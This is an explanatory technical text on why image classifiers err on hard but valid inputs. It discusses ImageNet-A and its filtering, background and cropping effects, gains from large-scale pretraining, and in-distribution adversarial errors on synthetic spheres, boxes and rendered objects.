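### Two per cent accuracy

Ordinary classifiers usually classify at least 90% of the standard ImageNet photographs in these 200 classes correctly. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, got about 2% of ImageNet-A right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% right.

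The two filter networks score close to zero by construction, so the informative result is that other networks do almost as badly. Let f be a filter network and g another network. The accuracy of g on photographs that f gets wrong is

P(g right | f wrong) = P(g right and f wrong) / P(f wrong).

If f and g each misclassified about 10% of ordinary photographs and their errors were independent, g would correctly classify about 90% of the photographs that f got wrong. A score of 2% means that g also misclassifies nearly all of them. The filter kept only the photographs on which f did worst, so the overlap may be smaller among milder errors. But it is large enough that a second network of a similar kind would be a poor check on the first.

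The team then tried to raise the score, with these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| New ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the textures of artworks | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million images in 21,000 classes | 11.41% |
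| Res2Net-50, which has different building blocks | 14.59% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Data augmentation methods create extra training images by altering existing ones. The best of them, CutMix, raised accuracy by only about five percentage points. Training on ten times as much data raised it by about nine. Changing the network's design helped more, although the transformer also used a lot of augmentation.

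Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. A ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of the set, or about 30 photographs per class, still got fewer than 2% of the remaining photographs right. The correct class was among its top five guesses less than 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The errors therefore have no simple common pattern that such a network could learn to correct from 6,000 examples.

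### What the classifiers respond to

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several types of failure. One is overgeneralizing a visual pattern. The networks tended to label thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators. Another is relying too much on colour and texture. In one case, a network confidently labelled a photograph "banana" but gave the correct label after the team changed the colours.

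Networks also learn to associate a class with its usual surroundings, because each training label applies to the whole image. They have associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. As a result, they can mislabel a photograph of a feeder without a bird, or of a bird in an unfamiliar place.

Other failures are harder to explain. Classifiers labeled different photographs of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". An engineer could list "unusual background" as a condition to avoid, but it is hard to think of a condition that would cover the alligator photographs.

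### Whether the photographs are inside the domain

All 7,500 photographs are valid inputs, and nearly all of them show something from the listed classes. If a developer's operational design domain (ODD) is "photographs that users take of wildlife", a user's photograph of a dragonfly is inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 images that belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles the triceratops in ImageNet. A specification that lists the classes excludes everything in ImageNet-O but not the dragonfly.

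It is less clear whether the photographs are in-distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-A as coming from a distribution unlike that of ImageNet's training images, and their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, a program runs two sets of images through an already trained network, which turns each image into a list of feature values. The program then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of those features:

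FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation, so the distance is zero when the two sets have the same average and the same spread. The FID is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them.

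This shows that ImageNet-A as a whole is not a random sample of ImageNet photographs. It doesn't show that the individual photographs fall outside ImageNet's distribution, because selection alone can produce a large distance. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone keeps only the tenth of the images with the highest values. The selected images all come from the original distribution, but they have a mean of about 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.41, which gives a distance of about 3.4 from the original set. The distance between two large random samples of the original set would be close to zero.

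The process that produced ImageNet could probably have produced photographs like those in ImageNet-A, though rarely, because ImageNet's builders also collected photographs from the web and had people check the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues considered filtering ImageNet's own test set instead of downloading new photographs. They found that some classes would have had no photographs left after the first round of filtering, which they attributed to the test set's small size. This is consistent with such photographs being rare within the distribution rather than outside it. Many of the photographs in ImageNet-A are therefore probably in-distribution individually, although the collection is not a fair sample of the distribution.

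A classifier could be 90% accurate on a random sample of photographs from these classes and still misclassify almost every photograph of this rarer kind.

### Background, framing and doubtful labels

A tighter specification might require the object to fill a reasonable part of the frame, which a person can check without knowing the model's answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are an important cause of the failures, so their work provides a test of how many errors this condition would remove.

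Li and colleagues noticed that the red foxes in ImageNet-A were often much smaller than those in ImageNet. ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in the water, while some of ImageNet-A's lie on a shore or leap through the air. They also used heatmaps to find the parts of 100 random photographs that most influenced a classifier's answer. The classifier got 6% of the photographs right. In about 70% of its errors, the influential area did not overlap with the object. It labelled one stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, largely because of the surroundings.

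Ten volunteers then drew a box around the object in each photograph, and Li and colleagues gave the classifiers only the contents of the box.

| Classifier | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

Cropping removes the background but also makes the object larger when the image is resized. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on cropped objects kept at roughly their original size. Its accuracy was 16.94%, so removing the background accounts for about two-thirds of its gain from cropping.

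ResNet-50's result needs some caution because ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because this kind of network got them wrong, and almost any change to such a photograph might lead the network to the right answer. However, the filter networks had already failed on ten crops of each photograph, and the other classifiers in the table also gained 11 to 29 points, so the background clearly matters.

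Even so, the best of these classifiers still got 40% of the cropped photographs wrong. A condition on framing would therefore exclude some errors but leave many. It would also be hard to meet in an automatic system, where nobody is there to draw the box. Li and colleagues tested the practical alternative of letting an object detector find candidate objects and then taking the most confident label. This raised the best classifier's accuracy from 44.70% to 53.95%.

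The volunteers also removed 127 photographs, or 1.7% of the set, that showed several kinds of object or an object they could not recognize even when they knew the label. One "ambulance" photograph contained no ambulance, and a photograph labelled "cucumber" showed eyeshades. The removed photographs are too few to explain an accuracy of 2%, but they matter for a model that gets more than 90% right.

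A study by Li and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the estimate of 90% for people. They made a harder subset of 3,286 photographs by removing those with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could recognize after cropping, and then restoring a normal amount of background. They trained four people on the classes and dropped two who failed to reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On 600 photographs from the subset, the remaining two got 79.5% and 76.7% right. For 92% of the photographs, at least one of them was right, so most were recognizable. The best classifier got 49.57% of the whole subset right.

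### Selection against one kind of network

ImageNet-A is also biased against networks that resemble the ones used to filter its images. ResNet-18 got 1.15% right, while AlexNet, a much weaker network, got 1.77%. ResNet-18 has the same basic design as the filter networks and probably shares more of their errors. Small differences in score therefore don't reliably show which classifier is better.

This objection doesn't explain why networks of very different designs also failed. DeiT-base, which doesn't use the convolutions at the core of ResNet-50, still got 72% of the photographs wrong. The filter exaggerated the average classifier's error rate, but it also exposed weaknesses that most classifiers of the time shared.

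### From 2% to 92.6%

Much larger training sets raised accuracy within months. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels and then trained further on ImageNet. A ResNeXt-101 network trained only on ImageNet classified 10.2% of ImageNet-A correctly. A network of the same design trained first on the Instagram images got 45.4%, and the training data must account for the difference. The largest Instagram-trained network got 61.0%.

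The larger training set also made the networks' confidence more useful for rejecting doubtful inputs. One measure of this is a classifier's accuracy on the photographs it is most confident about, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. For the network trained only on ImageNet, this average was 12.3%, barely above its 10.2% accuracy on the whole set, so letting it decline the photographs it was least sure about would hardly have helped. For the largest Instagram network, the average was 82.4%, compared with 61.0% on the whole set.

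In April 2025, Meta's largest Perception Encoder reached 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Perception Encoder*). It learned from 5.4 billion captioned images from the web, then from 22 million videos with computer-written captions. Like CLIP, it can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. Three other large models in the same comparison also exceeded 90%.

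The smaller versions did much worse:

| Perception Encoder | Parameters for images | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| Medium | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Large | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The small and large versions differ by 7 points on ordinary photographs and by 30 points on ImageNet-A. Someone who chose the small version to save computing power, on the strength of its ordinary accuracy, would give up far more reliability on hard photographs than the ordinary test suggests. The larger versions also received images at higher resolution, which probably helps with small objects. (The scores on ImageNet-A can be higher than on ordinary ImageNet because the ordinary test includes all thousand classes, many of them near-identical breeds of dog.)

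The large version scored 92.6%, slightly above the 90% estimate for graduate students. But the photographs in ImageNet-A have been on the public web for years, so a training set of billions of web images may include some of them, a risk Li and colleagues warned of in 2021. Any such overlap is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the small version was trained on the same 5.4 billion pairs and scored 30 points lower, although a larger network can also memorize more.

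### Whether the weakness went or only these examples

ImageNet-A largely recorded the limits of one generation of classifiers, which better training has since overcome on these photographs. But a high score on a filtered set shows only that a new model doesn't share the old model's errors. Finding the new model's own errors requires filtering again, this time for photographs that the new model gets wrong.

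Suppose that a new classifier is a hundred times better than the two filter networks on the dragonfly photographs, so that a filter built from it keeps 0.11% of them instead of 11%. About 89 of the 81,413 would remain, enough to fill the quota of 80 if most of them were clear and correctly labelled. The new classifier would score 0% on that set. Adversarial filtration can therefore produce a test with 0% accuracy for any classifier that makes errors, if the supply of photographs is large enough. As classifiers improve, one has to search more photographs to find each error, but a score on the finished set does not measure this.

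*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. Its builders started with photographs that had captions and looked for pairs that models such as CLIP matched wrongly. Let S(i, t) be the similarity that a model assigns to image i and caption t. For two photographs with captions (i₀, t₀) and (i₁, t₁), the builders counted a mismatch when

S(i₀, t₀) < S(i₀, t₁), or S(i₀, t₀) < S(i₁, t₀),

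or when the same happened with the roles of the two photographs reversed. Such pairs usually look alike and show similar things. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, such as "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. The builders kept a question only if two people independently agreed on the answers.

Each test item in *NaturalBench* combines two photographs with two questions, so that a model can't score well without using the images. A model that always gives the same answer to a question is wrong about one of the two photographs. In an older benchmark, the right answer to one question about whether an artwork exists as a painting was "yes" 97.5% of the time, so a language model that received no images could learn to answer it.

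| | Single answers correct | All four answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

The last column makes the gap between o3 and people look larger than it is for a single question. If o3's four answers were independent, it would get all of them right 0.861⁴, or 55%, of the time, which is almost exactly its score. It trails people by 37 points on complete items but by about 11 points on single answers, though an error rate of 14% is still high for questions that people almost always get right.

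For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 44%, while its actual score is 39.6%, so its errors are spread over more of the items than chance would suggest. One cause is a preference for certain answers. Most of the models favoured "yes" or, in multiple-choice questions, "B". A model normally picks answer a₀ over a₁ when

P(a₀ | question, image) − P(a₁ | question, image) > τ, with τ = 0.

When the experimenters instead adjusted τ for each item so that the model had to give each answer twice, GPT-4o's score on complete items rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The model had often ranked the photographs correctly but still given its usual answer. This correction can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing that four questions belong together. Further training on half of the items raised GPT-4o's score on the other half by about 10 points. The same approach had failed for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

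The builders did not filter the questions against the models they later tested. But many of those models use CLIP to process images, so they may share the confusions used to select the photographs. The makers of the closed models do not say which components those models use.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced all three commercial models in the table. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives results for newer models on VisRO, a collection of 24 kinds of visual puzzle that includes counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. Each kind has an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution version. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones, compared with 87.6% and 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon and 71.3% and 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. These models answered without any training on the puzzles, so the out-of-distribution version is outside the benchmark's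 training distribution but not necessarily outside theirs, and it may simply be harder. Constructed puzzles are also not a substitute for a new set of filtered photographs. Still, the results suggest that even strong general models make many errors on visual tasks, and that the best and worst models differ widely. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only about 30% of the in-distribution puzzles.

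### Why resistance to small changes does not carry over

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 22 models that handle both images and text. Versions of CLIP that had been adversarially trained to resist small changes got 34.17% of ImageNet-A right, which was lower than standard CLIP. They did no better on photographs of objects with a wrong name attached, getting 31.6% right. SigLIP2, which learned from a larger and differently chosen collection of images and captions, did best in nearly every test.

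Jia and colleagues compared a family of three standard CLIP models from OpenAI with a family of six robust ones. Accuracy on ImageNet-A depends heavily on a model's size, so some of the difference could come from size if the two families contained different mixes of sizes. The result does agree with the earlier one for ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 2.17% to 1.68% with adversarial training, although such a small drop near zero is weak evidence by itself.

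One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features. A clear close-up contains plenty of other evidence, but the network may also need these patterns to recognize a fox that is small, half hidden and in front of an unusual background.

A network can also have high accuracy on ImageNet-A without resisting small changes to its input. Orhan attacked the largest Instagram network with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 6% of the brightest value in the image. The network, which had received no adversarial training, got 0.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right after 50 steps, although its 29.7% accuracy after ten steps had suggested a useful degree of robustness. An adversarially trained network got 47.9% right under the same 50-step attack, though its accuracy on unaltered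 photographs was only 65.3%, compared with 85.4% for the Instagram network.

The two goals do not always conflict. AdvProp, the method behind the best classifier in the cropping experiment, also trains on adversarial images, but it adds them to the ordinary ones. It raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 6.6 points. How developers train on adversarial images may therefore matter more for difficult photographs than whether they do.

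## Errors inside a training distribution that is known exactly

Nobody can calculate how likely a particular photograph was to appear in ImageNet, so developers can't rule out that ImageNet-A's photographs came from outside the training distribution. When researchers write the program that generates the data, they know the distribution exactly and can check whether an input belongs to it. Even when an input does belong, a network that made no errors in millions of random tests can still be wrong about it.

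### Two spheres, one inside the other

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, an inner one of radius 1 or an outer one of radius 1.3. Each input is a list of the point's n coordinates. To draw a point, a program picks n numbers from a normal distribution, divides each by the Euclidean norm of the list and, for the outer sphere, multiplies the results by 1.3. Every point on a given sphere is therefore equally likely.

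The right answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre, √(x₁² + … + x_n²). A one-line program that compares this distance with 1.15 never makes an error, and no change shorter than 0.15 can alter its answer.

The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and took 500-dimensional inputs. After training on 50 million different points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on either sphere is probably below 3 in 10 million.

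The team then searched for errors by running projected gradient descent from correctly classified points for up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point to its original distance from the centre after each step. Any error found this way lies on the same sphere as the starting point, so it has the same correct label and was just as likely to appear in training.

On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The errors depended on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a network of the same design made no errors after training on just 100 points. The search also found no errors in the tests with 10 to 90 dimensions, though this doesn't prove there were none. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7.

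A monitor that rejects improbable inputs would be useless here, because all points on a sphere are equally probable. Gilmer and colleagues add that these errors do not form a distinct class, since most misclassified points on the sphere are close to correctly classified ones.

### Right on average, wrong along most axes

A simpler network let the team see what had gone wrong. It rotates the input to get new coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀ and answers "outer" if

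α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where training determines the coefficients α. The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. A coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere.

With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range. With one million training points, the network still made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. (The paper gives 325 wrong coefficients in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.)

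Suppose, for example, that half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its total is about 0.8. On the outer sphere, the total is about 0.8 × 1.69 = 1.35. Both totals are on the correct side of 1, and the chance of a random point being misclassified is below 1 in 10³⁰. But an inner point is misclassified if more than five-sixths of its squared length is in the first group, since 1.1 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 1. A typical inner point has to move only about 0.36 to reach a point that is misclassified.

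Training does not reliably correct such coefficients, because it minimizes the average loss and random points produce almost no errors. The team started the network with 500 correct coefficients and continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the team could find errors again. The network had become more confident about typical points and worse on rare ones.

### Why a tiny error set lies close to most points

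Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a given error rate has errors close to most points on the sphere.

Let p be the share of the unit sphere that a classifier gets wrong. The errors could form one patch or many. To keep them as far as possible from everything else, one should gather them into a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut:

E = {x on the sphere : x₁ > t}.

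This follows from the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere. Among all sets of a given size, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. So if most points are close to a cap, at least as many are close to any other error set of the same size.

The next step is to find where the cut lies. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. For large n, the first coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap therefore contains a share p of the sphere when

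t ≈ z/√n,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p.

For an error rate of one in a million, z ≈ 4.75. In 500 dimensions, √n ≈ 22.4, so t ≈ 4.75/22.4 ≈ 0.21. Half of all points have x₁ > 0 and so lie on the cap's side of the equator. A point on the equator is about 12 degrees of arc from the cap, or about 0.21 in a straight line, and the points on the cap's side are closer. At least half of all points are therefore within about 0.21 of an error.

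Two random points x and y are much farther apart. Their squared distance is

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2(x·y).

The product x·y behaves like a single coordinate, so it is close to zero, and the distance is close to √2 ≈ 1.41.

In three dimensions, a cap with a millionth of the sphere's area stays close to the pole, and half of all points on the sphere are more than about 1.41 away from it. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator, so a cap can reach almost to the equator and still contain very little of the sphere. The table gives the largest possible median distance from a random point to an error.

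| Error rate | 3 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.27 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.41 | 0.31 | 0.018 |

The last column has as many dimensions as the German sign reader's images, but it doesn't apply to them because they are not spread evenly over a sphere.

Reducing the error rate does little to move the errors farther away. In 500 dimensions, making errors a million times rarer raises the limit on their distance from 0.21 to 0.31. Doubling the limit to 0.42 would require an error rate of about 1 in 10²¹.

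The team compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors for the team to measure its error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. The main network's errors were closer than the theorem requires. The search found them at a distance of 0.18, while the limit is about 0.22 at an error rate of 3 in 10 million and higher at lower rates.

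### What the distribution does guarantee

The best reply is that such errors hardly matter if inputs are drawn at random from the distribution. A network with an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ that classified a million such inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of making even one error. For inputs drawn this way, specifying the distribution gives excellent assurance that the network will classify them correctly.

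That assurance no longer holds once an attacker chooses the inputs, even if every point is on a sphere. A tighter specification could require a trusted process to draw every input at random, which can be checked by securing the source. No condition on a single point could replace this requirement, except one that computes the point's distance from the centre, which would make the network unnecessary.

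The failure isn't inherent in the task either, since the one-line program solves it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that can produce a robust classifier for the spheres. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails in a different way. It tends to put outer points on the inner sphere, because two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.3 × √2 ≈ 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is only about √(1 + 1.69) ≈ 1.64 from a random point on the inner one.

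### Errors under random noise

The same geometry links an attacker's tiny changes to errors under ordinary noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a clean image. All the noisy versions of that one image form another distribution that is known exactly.

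For a linear model, the errors lie beyond a flat boundary at some distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is normal with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy images cross the boundary, then

d = σz,

with z defined as before. Suppose σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model gets 1% of the noisy images wrong. Then z ≈ 2.33, and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy version is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

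Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise as small as an attacker's change may cause no errors at all. Ford and colleagues used much larger noise, which has a measurable error rate, to estimate how far away the nearest error is. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy versions "miniature poodle", and the formula predicted that the nearest such error was at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, so a prediction for one label can greatly overstate how safe an image is.

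A theorem about noisy images applies to every classifier, including nonlinear ones. If a classifier gets a share p of an image's noisy versions wrong, at least half of those versions are within σz of an error. A flat boundary is the best case. An operational design domain (ODD) that includes a grainy camera at night therefore also includes images close to errors, unless the classifier makes almost no errors on grainy images.

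Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. Training on noise and adversarial training each made networks more resistant to noise and small adversarial perturbations, but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images. On the most severe contrast test, adversarial training lowered accuracy from about 85% to 55%. A carmaker that adversarially trained its sign-recognition network could therefore make it less reliable in bad weather.

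Measuring accuracy on noisy inputs is also an easy way to check a claimed defence. Several defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers didn't improve accuracy in noise either, so this test would have given their developers reason to doubt them.

### Boxes that a single number can separate

*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) uses an even easier task. Each coordinate is a random number between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. The classes form two boxes with a wide gap between them, so you can always tell them apart by picking any single coordinate and checking whether it is above 15.

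Their search method, CMA-Search, needs no gradients:

1. It starts from a correctly classified point and generates a group of random variations around it.
2. It runs the network on each one and ranks them by how little confidence the network has in the right answer.
3. It shifts the centre of the next group towards the best variations, and stretches the group in the directions that worked.
4. It stops when the network makes an error or the search reaches its limit, which was 1,500 rounds for the boxes.

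An error counts only if the point is still inside its box. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified points from which the search finds such an error. For each network, the team used 1,000 starting points and repeated the test ten times.

Networks with more than 99% accuracy had attack rates close to 100% until the training set became very large. A linear model shows how such errors can exist in such a simple task. Suppose it adds 350 of a point's 500 coordinates, subtracts the other 150, and chooses the second class when this score is above 3,000. Scores average 0 in the first box and 6,000 in the second, and a random point is misclassified less than once in 10³⁹ tries. But at the corner of the first box where the 350 added coordinates are all 10 and the 150 subtracted ones are all −10, the score is 5,000, so the model chooses the wrong class.

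That corner is far from a typical point. Even reaching a point just over the threshold requires changing each coordinate by 6 on average, while two random points in the box typically differ by about 8 per coordinate. Madan and colleagues describe the errors as nearby but state no maximum distance, so an attack rate of 100% means that the search could reach an error from every starting point without leaving the box, not that every point had an error as close as those on the spheres.

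When the team plotted slices through the data, the errors formed a continuous region on the side of the box facing the other class. They conclude that the networks had misjudged where the class ends, rather than learned scattered spikes of error that smoother training might remove. High dimensions make this mistake likely. In 500 dimensions, fewer than 1 in 10,000 random points in the first box have an average coordinate above 1, whereas the average at the corner facing the other class is 10. A training set of ordinary size therefore contains no points from that part of the box. For the spheres, by contrast, *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that the network had overfitted locally, even though the labels contain no noise.

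### Rendered objects under known cameras and lights

Madan and colleagues then moved from lists of numbers to images. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models from 11 object categories, all with the same plain material and background. Ten numbers set the camera's position, direction, rotation and field of view. Another eleven per light set its position, direction, size and colour, and each scene had one to four lights. The program drew these numbers from fixed ranges, so the team could tell whether any new view belonged to the training distribution.

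The search started from a correctly classified image and changed either the camera or the lights for up to 15 rounds. The table also lists each network's accuracy multiplied by the share of images for which the camera search found no misclassification, a rough equivalent of robust accuracy.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Camera attack rate | Average camera change | Light attack rate | Correct and survived camera search |
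|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 22% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 32% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 45% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 38% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 9% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 9% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 9% |

The errors did not cluster in any part of the camera's range. Upside-down objects, for example, were not clearly harder for the networks than upright ones. Tightening the operational design domain (ODD) with a simple limit on viewing angle or distance would therefore not have excluded most of the errors.

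### How much the 71% means

The main network for the spheres made no errors in 20 million random tests. The ResNet-18 here gets one random image in four wrong, so finding an error near a correct image is much less surprising. If nearby views were as unrelated as random ones, at least one in a set of five would be wrong 76% of the time, and the search tries many views. Nearby views are related, and the small size of the camera changes is still informative. But the attack rates largely follow ordinary accuracy. The two most accurate networks have the lowest camera attack rates, and the three least accurate have the highest. The experiment is therefore evidence that a mediocre classifier's errors are mixed in among its correct answers, not that a classifier found to be almost perfect in testing has hidden errors.

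Madan and colleagues give the size of the camera changes as a percentage of the camera's range. The camera can be up to 8 units from the centre of the scene in any direction. If that means its range is 16 units, a 1.83% change is about 0.3 units. A sideways move of that size changes the viewing angle by about 4 degrees when the camera is 4 units from the object. When the camera is 1 unit away, the angle changes by about 17 degrees, which people would notice.

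Some views may be unclear to people too. The program chose camera positions and rotations at random, so it could show a plain grey object from below, upside down and in coloured light. The team notes that unusual viewpoints and upside-down objects affect human vision. The label is certain because it comes from the 3D model, but the team didn't ask people to classify the images, so we can't tell how many of the errors a person would also have made.

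The sample was also small. Rendering is slow, so each attack rate comes from 20 images and ten repeats. Even if all 200 starting images were different, the 71% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

The team also searched near real ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. Both a ResNet-18 and CLIP made errors on these new views, but the team left out blurry results and describes the views as only approximately in-distribution. The rendered objects are better evidence. A similar test on a network with 99.9% accuracy, with people judging the same views, would provide even better evidence.

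### Whether more data removes the errors

More data can remove the errors in simple cases. The quadratic network made errors after training on a million points but none after training on an unlimited supply. On the boxes, the attack rate fell only once the training set was large enough. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as much data, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough.

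Two measurements can't establish how quickly the data requirement grows for larger inputs. If every fivefold increase in dimensions takes 100 times the data, 500 dimensions need 100 times as much as 100 dimensions do. If the requirement instead grows exponentially, as Madan and colleagues think, and every 80 extra dimensions take 100 times the data, 500 dimensions need 10¹⁰ times as much as 100 do, which nobody could collect.

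Adding known errors to the training set didn't help. In 100 dimensions, the team added 20,000 errors to 100,000 ordinary points and retrained the network, but the attack rate stayed at 100%. They regard this as training on a slightly larger set, since the errors came from the same distribution as the other points.

Robustness also depended on parts of training other than the data. In 20 dimensions, the team took a robust network trained on 100,000 points and varied one part of its training at a time. The attack rate was 8% with newly drawn data, 22% with a different random sequence of training steps, and 99% with different starting values for the network's parameters. All of these networks would have looked equally good in an ordinary test, so a developer could get a robust or a fragile network by luck and not know which one they had.

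For large image classifiers, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered photographs in visible ways, for example by laying geometric patterns over them. The average success rate of these attacks, in per cent, followed

55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images).

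Ten times the data therefore lowers the rate by only about 3 percentage points. The formula gives about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and size had a stronger effect. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3% after training on a carefully selected set less than a hundredth the size of the largest. The altered photographs were not in-distribution, so the formula can't be applied directly to the errors on spheres or boxes, but it does suggest that simply collecting more photographs is a slow way to make a model robust.

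### Which assumptions hold for photographs

The theorem about the spheres relies on the data being spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a similar limit holds for MNIST's handwritten digits, which vary widely in some directions and very little in most others. They made a flat cut across the direction of greatest variation to construct a set that contains 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a much more robust network with a similar error rate, and adversarial training had already achieved a distance of about 5.0 with an error rate of 1.4%.

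Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this check into a general method. For an error rate α and a budget ε, they define

h(α, ε) = the smallest share of inputs within ε of any set that contains at least a share α of them.

If a classifier's error rate is α, at least some share h of inputs must be within ε of an error. On a high-dimensional sphere, h is close to 1 even when α and ε are small. Researchers estimated h for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by searching for sets with few neighbours. In most settings, their estimate was far below the share of inputs on which the best adversarially trained networks failed. Such a search might miss unusual sets or misjudge them from limited data, but *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a tighter method and also concluded that this kind of geometry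 is not the main cause of the errors on the datasets it tested.

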